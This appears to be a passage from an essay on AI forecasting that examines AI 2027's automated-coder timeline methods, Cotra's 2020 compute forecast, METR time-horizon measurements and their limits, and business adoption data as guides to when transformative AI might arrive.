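T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T

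so with T at five months, the curve reaches infinity after 50 months, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. Lifland and colleagues now say that people disagree strongly about this assumption and that it can lead to "vastly different predictions". They also say it is unclear what length of task, if any, would mean that AI could replace programmers.

They have therefore added other ways of estimating the date of the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire all its human programmers than give it up. The one they like best uses the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. If u is the speed-up now, U is the speed-up an automated coder would give, and the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months, the time left is

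d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. But the present speed-up, u, is disputed. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 times on average. Setting u to 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and setting it to 4 moves the date to September 2027.

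Kokotajlo was encouraged that this method, the task-length method and a third one based on revenue gave similar dates. But all three feed into the same model, and the same people chose the inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their timelines also lengthened during 2025, and then *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

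An earlier and very thorough forecast, one of the long reports Karnofsky had in mind, went wrong in the other direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need and when somebody could afford it. According to a retrospective by Alexander, quoted by a reader in the comments on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, she was close on the price of computing and on how much companies would spend. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 243 instead of 3.7. She had relied mainly on one paper about an old image-recognition task, where progress was slower.

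Cotra had said she was least sure of this number, a kind of warning Asimov never gave about his predictions. Her case supports Karnofsky's view that modern forecasters are more careful, but it weakens his hope that care will make them much more accurate. It also shows that errors about AI don't always come from excitement.

### Hours of work and shares of firms

METR's time horizon is the most quoted curve of AI capability. METR gives models software tasks, estimates how long a skilled person would need for each, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, describes how quickly progress outpaced her forecast. In January 2026 the best model measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and she guessed that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks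 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

She warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally. The model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and few long ones remained to distinguish it from a better model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR said that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's 20 November update, describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

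Equal distances on the time-horizon chart also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people thirty minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both appear as tenfold gains on the chart, so some of the early progress was probably easier than it seemed.

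A bigger question is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy problems because a program has to be able to mark each answer right or wrong. He compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI uses its own agents. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that the agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's curve would suggest.

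According to OpenAI's newest figures, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They fail more than half, though METR had put another company's model at about 12 hours in February. Success rates range from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs them. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, and a shift to harder tasks would hide some of the progress. Even so, doubling the success rate since March is fast, and METR's findings at Anthropic point to faster progress than those of Naam, who had no comparable data from the company.

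In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, an increase of a little over a fifth. Over roughly the same months, the METR record more than tripled, from about five hours to at least 16. If adoption followed a standard S-shaped curve through the two survey figures, it would pass 50% around the end of 2029 and 90% in 2035. Two points are far too few to trust such a curve, but anyone who expects society to change by 2028 needs to explain why firms will soon adopt AI much faster.

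Heavy users may be transforming their work even if the share of firms using AI hardly moves, because the survey counts a bakery that drafts a menu with a chatbot the same as a bank that replaces a department. At OpenAI, the work agents did each day rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days per researcher. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI a day, 62% more than in September. According to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and the survey doesn't reflect this growth. But OpenAI's specialists say that the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people.

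Forecasters who agree about benchmark progress can therefore disagree completely about when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone may expect it late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

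Neither the time horizon nor the share of firms measures social consequences directly. A forecaster in 1910 could have used a count of car owners to estimate how fast cars were spreading, but to foresee the growth of suburbs, he would also have had to ask where those owners would choose to live. Similar questions about AI include who will train junior lawyers if software does the work they used to learn on, and what parents will tell their children to study. A scenario can raise such questions, but *AI 2027* is set mostly inside one company and two governments.
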